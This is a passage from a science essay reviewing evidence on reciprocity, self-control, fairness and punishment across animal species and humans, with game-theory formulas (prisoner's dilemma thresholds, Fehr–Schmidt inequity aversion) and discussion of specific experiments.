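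Two laboratory experiments seemed to confirm that reciprocity is fragile. David Stephens and colleagues had blue jays play a prisoner's dilemma for food. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The jays cooperated consistently only when their partner played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, and the food piled up in a clear tube over several rounds before the birds could eat it. When they could eat after every round, cooperation collapsed. Hauser and colleagues let cotton-top tamarins pull a tool that fed only their partner. The tamarins pulled more often for partners that always pulled for them than for partners that never did, but they pulled less than half the time overall, and less often as each game went on.

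### Bats, rats and monkeys that repay

Field researchers had already reported reciprocity in several species. Vampire bats that fail to find blood can starve within days, and in 1984 Gerald Wilkinson described roost-mates regurgitating blood for them. That year, Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney reported that wild vervet monkeys paid more attention to an unrelated monkey's recorded call for support if that monkey had recently groomed them. Stevens and Hauser objected that it was unclear what the animals in such studies lost and gained, and that exchanges between non-relatives were rare.

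Later work on the bats answers much of the second objection. Gerald Carter and Wilkinson withheld food from captive vampire bats one at a time and recorded which others fed them. They reported in 2013 that the amount of food a bat had received from another was a better predictor than kinship of how much it gave in return. Claudia Rutte and Michael Taborsky gave rats a stick that, when pulled, delivered food only to a neighbour. Rats pulled it more often for a partner that had helped them before, and those that had received help also pulled more often for a stranger.

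An animal that has received help can help a stranger without remembering who did what, because being treated well can make it more generous. Returning help to a particular partner requires recognizing that individual, but not necessarily tracking how much help it owes, because the animal may just come to like those who have been good to it. Stevens and Duque (2016), in *The psychology of reciprocal altruism*, accept that different forms of reciprocity need different psychological building blocks.

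Humans also use simpler rules when another task occupies their memory. In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and Claus Wedekind, some people played a memory game between rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They switched from strategies that needed a lot of memory to a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, but the overall outcomes were about the same.

Natural selection may also solve the patience problem by making animals enjoy helping a regular companion, if such help has benefited the helpers over many generations. A bat that enjoys helping doesn't need to foresee the night when it will go hungry itself, just as a jay that wants food at once in the laboratory still stores acorns in autumn. So the evidence does not support a single level of capability below which reciprocity is impossible. A bat can sustain a simple exchange with a familiar companion, though more capable minds can probably manage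 longer delays and more partners, and keep fairer accounts of help given and received.

### Self-control in 36 species

Self-control is easier to test across many species. MacLean, Hare and colleagues (*The Evolution of Self-Control*, 2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primate species, on one or both of two tasks.

In the "A-not-B" task, an animal found food under the same container three times in a row. The experimenter then hid food there again but moved it to another container in full view of the animal. The animal had one chance to search and passed if it did not go back to the old container. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube and counted how many times in ten trials the animal still went round to the end instead of bumping into the wall in front of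 the food.

Absolute brain volume predicted performance best. It accounted for 60 per cent or less of the variation between species, depending on the measure, and for somewhat more among primates alone. Brain volume relative to body size accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in the combined score across all species. MacLean and colleagues tested the effect of group size only in primates. Species that live in larger groups did no better, although a popular theory holds that social life drove the evolution of primate intelligence. The variety of foods in a species' diet was a strong predictor, and together with brain volume it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation among primates.

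This looks like a gradual rise. MacLean and colleagues used the logarithm of brain volume, so on their fitted line each doubling of brain volume adds the same amount to the score. They also estimated the scores of extinct ancestors and inferred a gradual improvement in the lineage leading to apes. But a straight line fitted to scattered points doesn't rule out a step.

Brain size is also less clearly the cause than the headline result suggests. Across all species, body mass predicted the combined score almost as well as brain volume did. The two models' AIC scores differed by 0.77, and researchers conventionally ignore differences below 2. Brain volume had a clear advantage only among primates, where the difference was 3.12. The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the study but got the lowest score on the A-not-B task.

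Later critics questioned what the tasks measure. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, praised the size of the dataset but denied that it gives insight into the evolution of self-control. Self-control in the stricter sense means declining a small reward now for a larger one later. An animal that goes round to the end of a tube gives up nothing, because reaching straight for the food would have failed. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, call the ability to hold back a movement "motor self-regulation" and treat it as one of the less demanding forms of control. Reciprocity mostly needs the ability to wait, which neither task measures directly.

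Birds also weaken the link between self-control and brain size. Kabadayi and colleagues found that the crow family's best performers matched great apes at holding back a movement, despite having far smaller brains. *Bird brains* notes that brain size did predict scores among the birds themselves. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird did well on the cylinder task. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, yet their results on the cylinder task led to a 2017 paper titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*

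Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed this and other data. Of five inhibition tasks, the A-not-B task grouped with a test of waiting for a larger reward, and the other three formed a separate group. One of those three, reaching around a clear screen, closely resembles the cylinder task. This suggests that the two tasks in the 2014 study may measure different abilities, although the evidence comes from only seven primate species. Dunbar and Shultz also dispute the 2014 study's conclusion about social life. They argue that animals in stable groups need self-control to stay together, for instance to stop feeding when the others move on, and that the original analysis treated group size as a cause of self-control when it may be a result.

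They also claim that there is a threshold. Only monkeys and apes did better than chance on the A-not-B task, which fits a proposal that true self-control depends on the frontal pole, a brain region found only in those animals. But each animal had a single trial, so a species with some ability could easily have failed to beat chance. Crows and parrots also tolerate long delays without a frontal pole, so patience doesn't require one.

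### When patience makes cooperation pay

Even if patience rises smoothly, it can produce a threshold in cooperation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how. Four letters stand for a player's possible payoffs in one round:

- $T$, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates
- $R$, the reward, when both cooperate
- $P$, the punishment, when both defect
- $S$, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects

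In a prisoner's dilemma, $T > R > P > S$. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It combines the player's patience with the chance of another round. A player who would value a guaranteed next round at 0.9 of this one, but has only an even chance of meeting the partner again, has a $\delta$ of 0.45.

Suppose that the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. Economists call this strategy "grim trigger". A player who always cooperates gets $R$ every round, which is worth

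$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects at once gets $T$ now and $P$ in every later round:

$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperation is at least as good if $R/(1-\delta) \geq T + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $R \geq T - \delta T + \delta P$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

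The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from defecting. With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the condition is $\delta \geq 2/4 = 0.5$. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player faces the same choice each round.

| Weight on the next round ($\delta$) | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.29 | 5.43 | Defect |
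| 0.49 | 5.88 | 5.96 | Defect |
| 0.51 | 6.12 | 6.04 | Cooperate |
| 0.70 | 10.00 | 7.33 | Cooperate |

When the player's patience rises slightly, from 0.49 to 0.51, the best choice switches from defecting in every round to cooperating in every round. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the player had acquired a new moral ability.

The threshold also depends on the partner's memory. If the partner registers each defection with only probability $q$, the required weight becomes $(T-R)/(T-R+q(R-P))$. With the payoffs above, it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when the partner misses half of all defections. Better memory in one animal can therefore make cooperation worthwhile for its partner.

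The condition for cooperation is stricter if a player thinks the partner is as likely to always defect as to play grim trigger. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives this condition as $\delta \geq (T-R+P-S)/(T-S)$. If $S = 0$ in the example, the threshold rises to 0.6.

Real people don't switch so sharply. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies in which 2,415 participants each played several repeated games. By the seventh game, when the basic patience condition held, 49 per cent cooperated in the opening round, compared with 14 per cent when it did not. Even when the condition held, cooperation ranged from almost zero to more than 85 per cent, depending on the payoffs and the chance of another round.

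Part of this spread comes from uncertainty about the partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed that uncertainty in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having 100 students play against a computer and telling them it would play grim trigger. The payoffs made cooperating the better choice only if the chance of another round was above 0.5. Students cooperated in 9.5 per cent of opening rounds when that chance was 0.1 and in 76 per cent when it was 0.7. But much of the rise came below the threshold, with cooperation over all rounds about 47 percentage points higher at 0.4 than at 0.1.

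This is to be expected if people judge the payoffs imperfectly, because the two choices are worth nearly the same close to the threshold. A sharp threshold in the best choice can therefore produce a gradual change in behaviour, and researchers who measure only behaviour may miss the threshold.

### Intelligence and cooperation in people

If capability helps people weigh the future, more intelligent people should cooperate more in repeated games. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested this with students at the University of Warwick. Participants took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play repeated games for money. In the main sessions, the experimenters had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them, and each person played a series of games with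 anonymous partners from the same group. In all, 792 people took part, including those in sessions that tested other games and personality traits.

In the main prisoner's dilemma, each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher-scoring groups eventually cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40 per cent.

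The patience condition alone does not explain this gap, because cooperation could benefit players in both groups. With the payoffs that Proto and colleagues used ($T = 50$, $R = 48$, $P = 25$), the threshold is only $2/25 = 0.08$. The groups differed in how consistently they kept cooperating. After a round in which both players had cooperated, lower scorers were more likely to defect, which gained them 2 points immediately but could lose them 23 points in every later round. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to apply it.

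In the prisoner's dilemma, the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more than the lower-scoring ones only when cooperation earned much more than defection. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it rose. By the last games of this version, conditional cooperation earned about 30.2 points a round against the mix of strategies in the higher-scoring groups, and constant defection earned 30.0. In the 75 per cent version, the corresponding figures were 46.9 and 32.7. In other games, which offered no immediate gain from breaking a cooperative pattern, the two groups kept to the pattern about equally well.

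Proto and colleagues found no evidence that more intelligent participants were kinder. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. So the difference in cooperation is one of moral performance, and it gives no reason to expect that intelligent people will be good to someone who can't repay them or retaliate. Cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in mixed ones, so lower scorers may have benefited from playing with higher scorers.

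That benefit may depend on people not knowing each other's scores. A follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less.

The experiment with the computer opponent distinguishes good judgment from cooperation more clearly. Students who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning earned more, and they less often cooperated after triggering the computer's permanent defection, when cooperating was pointless. They did not cooperate more overall, but the higher-scoring half responded more strongly to the chance of another round, cooperating more when it was high.

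The same students were also more likely to stop cooperating as a game went on. Duffy and colleagues suggest that they were trying to defect in the last round, when the computer could no longer punish them. For a player who didn't know when each game would end, the best strategy was worth 4,050 points over the whole experiment. A player who knew could have earned up to 4,680 by cooperating until the final round and then defecting.

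## Fairness and reactions to unequal rewards

Animals that cooperate have to divide what they gain, and one that always gets the smaller share may do better with another partner. Inequity aversion, a negative reaction to unequal rewards that depends on comparing oneself with another, could protect such an animal from exploitation. People object to getting less than others and, less reliably, to getting more.

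Protesting at a partner's better treatment seems to demand a lot of an animal. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) argue in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* that the animal must keep track of both rewards, compare them by some principle such as equality, and realise that the person handing them out could have treated both animals the same. If any part of morality has a threshold, this kind of protest is a good candidate.

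### Cucumber and grapes

The best-known evidence that animals object to getting less comes from Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*. Two brown capuchin monkeys sat side by side, separated by mesh. An experimenter gave each in turn a small rock, and the monkey had 60 seconds to hand it back in exchange for food. Capuchins much prefer grapes to cucumber, but these monkeys normally traded for cucumber without trouble. The monkey under study always got cucumber, and only its partner's situation changed:

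| Condition | What happened on the partner's side |
|---|---|
| Equality | The partner traded a rock for cucumber |
| Inequality | The partner traded a rock for a grape |
| Effort control | The partner got a grape for doing nothing |
| Food control | There was no partner, and the experimenter put a grape in the empty place |

When the partner traded for a grape, the monkeys kept the rock or refused the cucumber in about half the trials. They refused even more often when the partner got a grape without trading. Some threw the rock or the food out of the chamber. These results come from five females, because males had shown no difference in response to equal and unequal rewards in preliminary tests.

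The females also refused more often in the food control than in the equality condition, although no partner was there to receive the grape. Brosnan and de Waal still thought the partner mattered. Refusals were more frequent when a partner got a free grape than when the grape went to an empty place. They also fell during the food control sessions, while they tended to rise when a partner was eating the grapes. But with five monkeys, the test for such trends could not give a p-value below 0.06, so no trend could have reached the usual significance level of 0.05.

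Refusing is also an odd way to object to inequality, because the partner keeps its grape. A formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 makes the problem clear:

$$U = x - \alpha \max(y-x,\,0) - \beta \max(x-y,\,0)$$

Here $x$ is one's own reward, $y$ is the other's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are how much one minds each unit of being behind and ahead, respectively. Suppose a piece of cucumber is worth 1 and a grape 4. A monkey that takes the cucumber gets $1 - 3\alpha$, and one that refuses it gets $-4\alpha$. Taking it is better by $1 + \alpha$, so the more a monkey minds being behind, the more reason it has to accept. A refusal makes sense only as a protest or an outburst. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raised this objection soon after the experiment, and Schweinfurth and Call (2021) discuss it in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*.

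### Envy or disappointment

A monkey that sees a grape and gets cucumber may simply be disappointed. In the 2003 experiment, grapes were visible in every condition except equality. The inequality condition therefore differed from the equality condition in two ways, because the monkey saw a better food and also saw its partner receive it.

To separate social comparison from disappointment, researchers can show an animal the better food without giving it to another animal. Some put it in an empty cage, as in the food control. Others hold up a grape before each trade and then give both animals cucumber. Animals that compare themselves with others should refuse more often when a partner gets the grape than in these controls, while animals that are only disappointed should refuse equally often in both.

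Ritov and colleagues applied this test to most of the published experiments. They identified 30 eligible publications and analysed the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. These included chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques, marmosets, parrots and crows. In every study, an animal could accept or refuse a reward while a partner fared better, equally well, or was absent. The analysis was a logistic regression:

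$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bx$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the animal refuses, and $x$ is 1 if the condition of interest holds and 0 if not. The effect $b$ is the change in the logarithm of the odds of refusal. The model lets $a$ and $b$ vary between species, studies and individuals, so that a few unusual animals can't create an overall effect. The last column below gives each effect as a refusal rate, assuming a typical animal would otherwise refuse 10 per cent of the time.

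| Comparison | Effect (95% interval) | p | Refusals, if otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner fared better, against all other conditions | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 | 12.6% |
| Better reward on show, against none on show | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 | 15.7% |
| Partner fared better, against better reward merely on show | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 | 10.0% |

The first two effects overlap, because animals could see a better reward whenever a partner received one. The third comparison, which uses the 17 studies (244 animals) that included both situations, is the most important. It shows no sign that the partner's treatment added to the effect of disappointment. Ritov and colleagues also found no effect of inequity when they analyzed only chimpanzees, only capuchins, or only species previously reported to show inequity aversion. They planned the first comparison before collecting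 the data and added the other two later, so their positive finding about disappointment needs confirmation.

A null result excludes large effects better than small ones. If the usual refusal rate is 10 per cent, the interval for the third comparison rules out an average rate above about 14 per cent when a partner gets a better reward. For capuchins, that comparison is based on three studies and 30 monkeys, and its interval reaches 0.830, which would double the rate to 20 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a real effect in capuchins, the species in which the debate began. Averaging across many species could also hide an effect in one of them.

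Missing data are a smaller concern, since only one of the seven studies that Ritov and colleagues could not include had reported inequity aversion. But their result applies only to this kind of task. Many dog experiments have reported inequity aversion, but Ritov and colleagues left them out because they usually measure how many commands a dog obeys before it stops.

Schweinfurth and Call think capuchins may object to inequality only under some conditions. They reviewed 17 studies and found that capuchins never objected when they got food without working for it. In tasks that required effort, nine datasets supported inequity aversion and six did not. Laboratories that fed their monkeys shortly before or after the test tended to get positive results, so perhaps monkeys refuse a poor reward such as cucumber only when they can expect other food. This pattern comes from five research facilities,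 and the median study had eight monkeys. Ritov and colleagues reply that hunger should suppress disappointment as well as inequity aversion, yet they found disappointment in their data.

Some of the better evidence for inequity aversion in capuchins comes from tasks in which the monkey pulls one of two drawers or bars to choose how to divide the food. Schweinfurth and Call count four of five data sets in its favour. In one experiment, capuchins preferred an equal division with a subordinate partner to one that favoured themselves, but the preference vanished when a screen hid the partner. A follow-up reproduced this preference only when both monkeys had worked for the food.

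### When a machine hands out the food

A chimpanzee may be disappointed by the food it gets or by the person who gives it. Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task* that chimpanzees resent an experimenter who could have given them something better. They tested this with nine chimpanzees. Each one took a tool from an apparatus, saw which food it would get, and could then put the tool back to get the food. Either a person or a machine distributed the food, and a partner was either present to receive the better food or absent.

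This experiment compared inequity aversion with two kinds of disappointment as explanations for reactions to unequal rewards. The table shows what each explanation predicts and the results of this experiment and a later one with bonobos.

| | Does a partner increase refusals? | Does a human distributor increase refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of inequity aversion | Yes | No |
| Prediction of disappointment about food | No | No |
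| Prediction of disappointment with the person | No | Yes |
| Result in chimpanzees | No | Yes |
| Result in bonobos | Only with the machine | No |

The chimpanzees refused 26.1 per cent of the time when a person distributed the food and 2.4 per cent when the machine did. They refused the person most often when no partner was there, the opposite of what we would expect if they were envious. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat may provoke competition for food, which makes it harder to refuse. They doubt that the chimpanzees refused as a tactic to get better food, because they rarely begged for it and usually just dropped the tool or moved away.

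If this explanation is right, chimpanzees expect that a particular individual should treat them a certain way, and react when that individual treats them worse than that. Such expectations may be a building block of fairness, but they don't require chimpanzees to compare themselves with anyone else.

Bonobos may react differently to unequal rewards. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with the same six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first, the bonobos traded a plastic tube for carrot or apple while a partner received either the same food or a grape. The researchers added data from an earlier experiment with the same design, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would trade were 3.25 times as high when both got the same food as when the partner got a grape. Refusals were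 still rare, with 57 in the 1,138 new trials.

Both foods were in view throughout, so seeing grapes can't by itself explain the difference. But the experimenter picked up a grape only in the unequal condition, which could have raised a bonobo's hopes or made it resent the experimenter.

The second study dealt with this problem by repeating the chimpanzee experiment, including the machine. The bonobos refused most often when the machine gave better food to a partner, and significantly more often than when it worked with no partner present, which disappointment with a person can't explain. With a human distributor, however, a partner's presence did not increase refusals, and the estimates point slightly toward a decrease. This conflicts with inequity aversion and with the first study, in which a human handed out all the food.

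Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for the missing effect and cautiously interpret their results as support for inequity aversion. The evidence is thin because only three bonobos worked with the machine, and all three had the sessions with a partner first, since the researchers had to repeat the sessions without one. The incomplete original sessions gave very similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

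### Chimpanzees and the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game avoids the main weakness of the cucumber test, because a refusal costs the better-off player money too. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. People typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

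In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) adapted the game for 11 chimpanzees. The proposer chose between two trays of raisins by pulling one halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, letting both eat, or refuse by leaving it alone for a minute. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder (8/2), while the split on the other tray varied.

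| Other tray | Proposers who chose 8/2 | Responders who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 | (no real choice) | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

People refuse an 8/2 offer most often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and least often when the only alternative was 10/0. They judge the proposer's intention as well as the result. The chimpanzees' refusals did not show this pattern and, if anything, showed the reverse.

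The chimpanzees could see what their partner would get. In a separate check, they looked into the partner's dishes, chose the tray with more food there, and walked round to eat it. They also rarely seemed upset. In an earlier study, the same individuals had thrown tantrums or made threatening displays 40 per cent of the time when they lost food they already had, but they did so in less than 2 per cent of trials here. Responders accepted even offers of no food more than half the time, partly because chimpanzees often couldn't stop themselves from pulling a rod that brought them nothing.

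By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting an 8/2 split is worth $2 - 6\alpha$ to the responder and refusing it is worth 0, so a responder should refuse only if $\alpha$ is above $1/3$. A chimpanzee that accepts may therefore still mind the inequality a little. Refusing also had a drawback that the formula leaves out. Live Science reported that the next round began at once if the responder accepted, but only after a full minute if it refused, so an impatient chimpanzee might take two raisins to avoid the wait. The delay could hide a mild dislike of unfair offers, but it is less likely to hide the strong reaction that people show.

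Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, came to the opposite conclusion. In their version, a chimpanzee chose between two tokens, one that brought equal rewards and one that favoured the chooser. Choosers divided the rewards equally when the partner had to cooperate in exchanging the token, but preferred the one that favoured themselves when the partner was passive. Children behaved the same way, and Proctor and colleagues take this as a sign that the human sense of fairness has a long evolutionary history.

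The switch is at least as good evidence of calculation as of a concern for fairness. A purely selfish chooser would offer an equal split if it expected the partner to block anything less, and would stop once the partner had no say. Better evidence that chimpanzees value fairness would be responders who turn down unfair offers or choosers who share when they don't have to.

A later experiment with chimpanzees reproduced some of the sharing but none of the refusals. Proposers tended to choose the options that gave more to the partner, and responders accepted every offer above zero. The proposers became less generous over time, so they were probably not trying to win acceptance.

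### Children in seven societies

The clearest evidence that individuals will give up rewards to avoid inequality comes from children. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children of similar age sat facing each other. An experimenter set out treats for both, and one child decided whether to accept the division. If that child refused, neither got anything. Some pairs got offers of one treat for the decider and four for the other child, and other pairs got the reverse. All pairs also got equal offers of one treat each, which showed how often children refused for reasons other than inequality.

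In all seven societies, children came to refuse a reward more often when they would get less than the other child. They did so by age four to six in Canada and the United States, but not until age ten in Mexico. The tendency grew stronger with age everywhere except Mexico.

Refusing a larger share was much less common. It appeared only in Canada, the United States and Uganda, and several years later than refusing a smaller one. In earlier research in Western countries, it emerged at about age eight. When the researchers asked children in the Boston area why they had refused the larger share, the children said that it was not fair, according to the Harvard Gazette (2015).

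The formula helps to explain why one form is rarer. Accepting one treat against four is worth $1 - 3\alpha$, so a child should refuse if $\alpha$ is above $1/3$, the same threshold as for the chimpanzees' 8/2 offer. Accepting four treats against one is worth $4 - 3\beta$, so refusing makes sense only if $\beta$ is above $4/3$, which means the child would have to mind being one treat ahead more than it enjoys having a treat. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that everyone's $\beta$ is below 1. A child who throws away four treats therefore probably has another motive besides avoiding a gap, perhaps following a rule about equal shares or protecting a reputation.

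Refusing a smaller share is weaker evidence of moral competence. It may reflect an early sense of fairness that children apply mainly to themselves, or only a wish not to fall behind a rival. Preschool children in the United States know that people are supposed to share equally, but are reluctant to accept less even when the other child deserves more. Blake and colleagues suggest that competition between children could explain the differences in the age at which they start refusing smaller shares. Many of the pairs in Mexico came from a small Maya community and already knew each other, so they may have had less reason to compete.

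Culture seems to matter more for refusing a larger share. Western parents tend to encourage independence, which may make children care about their reputation earlier. Societies where strangers often trade with each other may also have stronger norms of equal division. Uganda doesn't fit a simple contrast between Western and other societies, although the Ugandan schools in the study had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Blake and colleagues warn that children in the other four societies may start refusing larger shares as teenagers or adults.

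### Why the gap need not be a matter of capability

One theory is that inequity aversion evolved in species whose members often cooperate with non-relatives. Taken at face value, the published reports fit this theory better than a rise with capability. Researchers have reported inequity aversion in capuchins, chimpanzees, marmosets and crows, but not in gorillas or orangutans, whose brains are far larger than a marmoset's. However, Ritov and colleagues found no effect when they pooled data from the species with positive reports, all of which are cooperative. The trait probably looks scattered across species because small experiments give inconsistent results. If larger studies confirm the bonobo finding, the theory would still have to explain why chimpanzees, which also cooperate a great deal, react differently.

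The limits of the cucumber test explain many of the positive results and make negative ones less convincing. But they don't explain why chimpanzees accept unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing would leave the partner with nothing too. In tests equivalent to the animal ones, people also react to a partner's better treatment, beyond any disappointment. On present evidence, humans probably differ from most other animals in how strongly they object to getting less.

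A threshold in capability is one possible explanation for this difference. Ritov and colleagues note that some species may lack the memory or reasoning that the comparison requires, but that chimpanzees can compare alternative possibilities and may instead lack the motivation. Chimpanzees may have little use for fairness if dominance already determines who eats what. Since no species between chimpanzees and humans survives, we can't tell whether the objection to getting less arose in one step or many.

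In humans, reactions to unequal rewards seem to change gradually with age, at least in the curves that Blake and colleagues fitted, although a smooth average can hide children who switch abruptly at different ages. Older children refuse a larger share in Boston but not in Dakar. Differences in general capability are unlikely to explain this, because children who keep four treats when another child gets one can presumably count as well as those who refuse.

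## Punishing those who break the rules

A person who turns down a miserly offer in the ultimatum game gives up money so that the proposer gets nothing. Biologists would usually call this punishment only if it later paid off. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, give the standard definition, which comes from the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker and has three parts:

1. One individual cheats, which lowers its partner's payoff.
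2. The partner accepts a temporary loss in order to reduce the cheat's payoff.
3. The cheat then cooperates more with the partner, who ends up better off.

An animal that lashes out at a cheat in anger has punished it if the cheat behaves better afterwards, even if the animal didn't foresee that result.

This definition covers second-party punishment, in which the victim is the punisher. Third-party punishment, on someone else's behalf, is better evidence of concern for a rule, because the punisher has no injury of its own to avenge. It is also harder to explain by natural selection, since the punisher gives something up for the victim's benefit. Raihani and Bshary think biologists have exaggerated this puzzle by assuming that the punisher will never meet the wrongdoer again. In a small community the two probably will meet again, and others will remember that the punisher confronted a cheat.

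### Bees and ants that destroy eggs

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers usually eat them. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody interfered. A laying worker replaces some of the colony's males with her own sons, but she does no other work. In a large colony, the gain and the loss balance when the proportion of workers that lay is

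$$\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

where $r$ is how closely the workers are related to each other. A honeybee queen mates with about ten males, so $r$ is only about 0.3 and the formula gives 54 per cent. In colonies that have lost their queen, where workers no longer destroy eggs, about 40 per cent lay. In colonies with a queen, between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent do.

A queen's scent can also discourage workers from laying, so the destruction of eggs may not account for the whole difference. But in a comparison of ten species, too, fewer workers lay where their eggs are less likely to survive.

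Eating workers' eggs makes laying less worthwhile, so over many generations natural selection favours workers that don't lay. The worker whose egg is eaten doesn't learn anything from the loss, so Ratnieks and Wenseleers call this policing, a term for acts against cheats that need not change their later behaviour. Some ants come closer to punishment by attacking the laying worker herself, which can make her ovaries shrink.

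An ant can police eggs by smell, without needing to know who is allowed to lay. Moore and Liebig (2024), in *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, propose that workers destroy an egg if it smells unfamiliar and lacks a chemical label that queens of established colonies put on theirs. In groups of workers regularly given worker-laid eggs, the share of worker-laid eggs that survived a day rose from 4 per cent at first to 77 per cent after nine weeks. In groups given queen-laid eggs instead, the share after nine weeks was 24 per cent.

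Policing in this species also appears only after a colony has grown large enough, according to *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*. In a young colony, the queen's eggs smell almost the same as the workers' eggs, and the workers eat neither. This is a threshold, but it depends on the state of the colony, and the ants in large colonies are not known to be any cleverer.

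### The cleaner fish's lost meal

A male cleaner wrasse's chasing of a cheating female meets the definition of punishment more fully. Raihani and colleagues tested eight pairs, using acrylic plates as clients. Each plate held fish flake and prawn, which cleaners prefer. Eating prawn represented biting the client's mucus, and eating flake represented removing its parasites. The experimenters took the plate away as soon as either fish ate prawn, so a female that ate prawn also ended the male's meal.

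Males chased females more often when the females had made the plate disappear. When the plate came back a minute later, females that had been chased ate less prawn, and the males got more food. When a partition prevented the chase, the females cheated as much as before and the males gained nothing.

Raihani and colleagues call this third-party punishment because in the wild the client is the main victim. But the male also loses when a client leaves, and in the experiment the client was a sheet of plastic, so only he could lose anything. He needs only a tendency to chase his partner when food vanishes. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, males punished the female just as much whether or not they could see her, which hints that they respond to some cue other than the cheating itself, perhaps her behaviour afterwards.

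### Chimpanzees and stolen food

In the experiment by Riedl and colleagues, as National Geographic describes it, 13 chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and bystander in three cages around a shared space. The victim worked sliders to move food through a puzzle box. Before the victim could eat, the thief had a chance to pull the food away with a rope. The bystander had another rope, which opened a trapdoor and dropped the stolen food out of the thief's reach. The bystander could never get the food for itself.

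Bystanders sometimes opened the trapdoor, but no more often after a theft than after the experimenter had taken the food away. It made no difference whether the victim was a close relative. Dominant chimpanzees did retaliate when their own food was stolen.

Jensen, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* that chimpanzees knocked food away from another chimpanzee that had stolen it from them, but not when they were merely worse off. Anger at the thief would be enough to explain this. A weaker animal may be just as angry but hold back because it fears what the thief will do next.

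Frans de Waal doubted that the trapdoor was very relevant to chimpanzee life, in which an ape rarely has the chance to remove another's food without getting the food itself. He also wanted to see how people would behave in the same apparatus if nobody told them what it was for. Keith Jensen, one of the experimenters, replied that the team had designed the test for captive chimpanzees. He also asked why, if animals do punish on others' behalf, researchers see so little sign of it.

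Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* reports on a group of chimpanzees that could work together for food in 94 hour-long sessions. They cooperated 3,565 times, and on 14 occasions a third chimpanzee, usually a dominant one, intervened against another's misbehaviour. That is about one intervention every seven hours in one small group, and a dominant animal might also be guarding its own access to the food. Still, because of these 14 cases, we can't say that chimpanzees never intervene this way outside the trapdoor test.

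### Breaking up fights

Dominant apes and monkeys sometimes step into a fight without taking sides. Primatologists call this policing too, although it differs from what bees do. It isn't punishment, because the intervener doesn't single out a wrongdoer.

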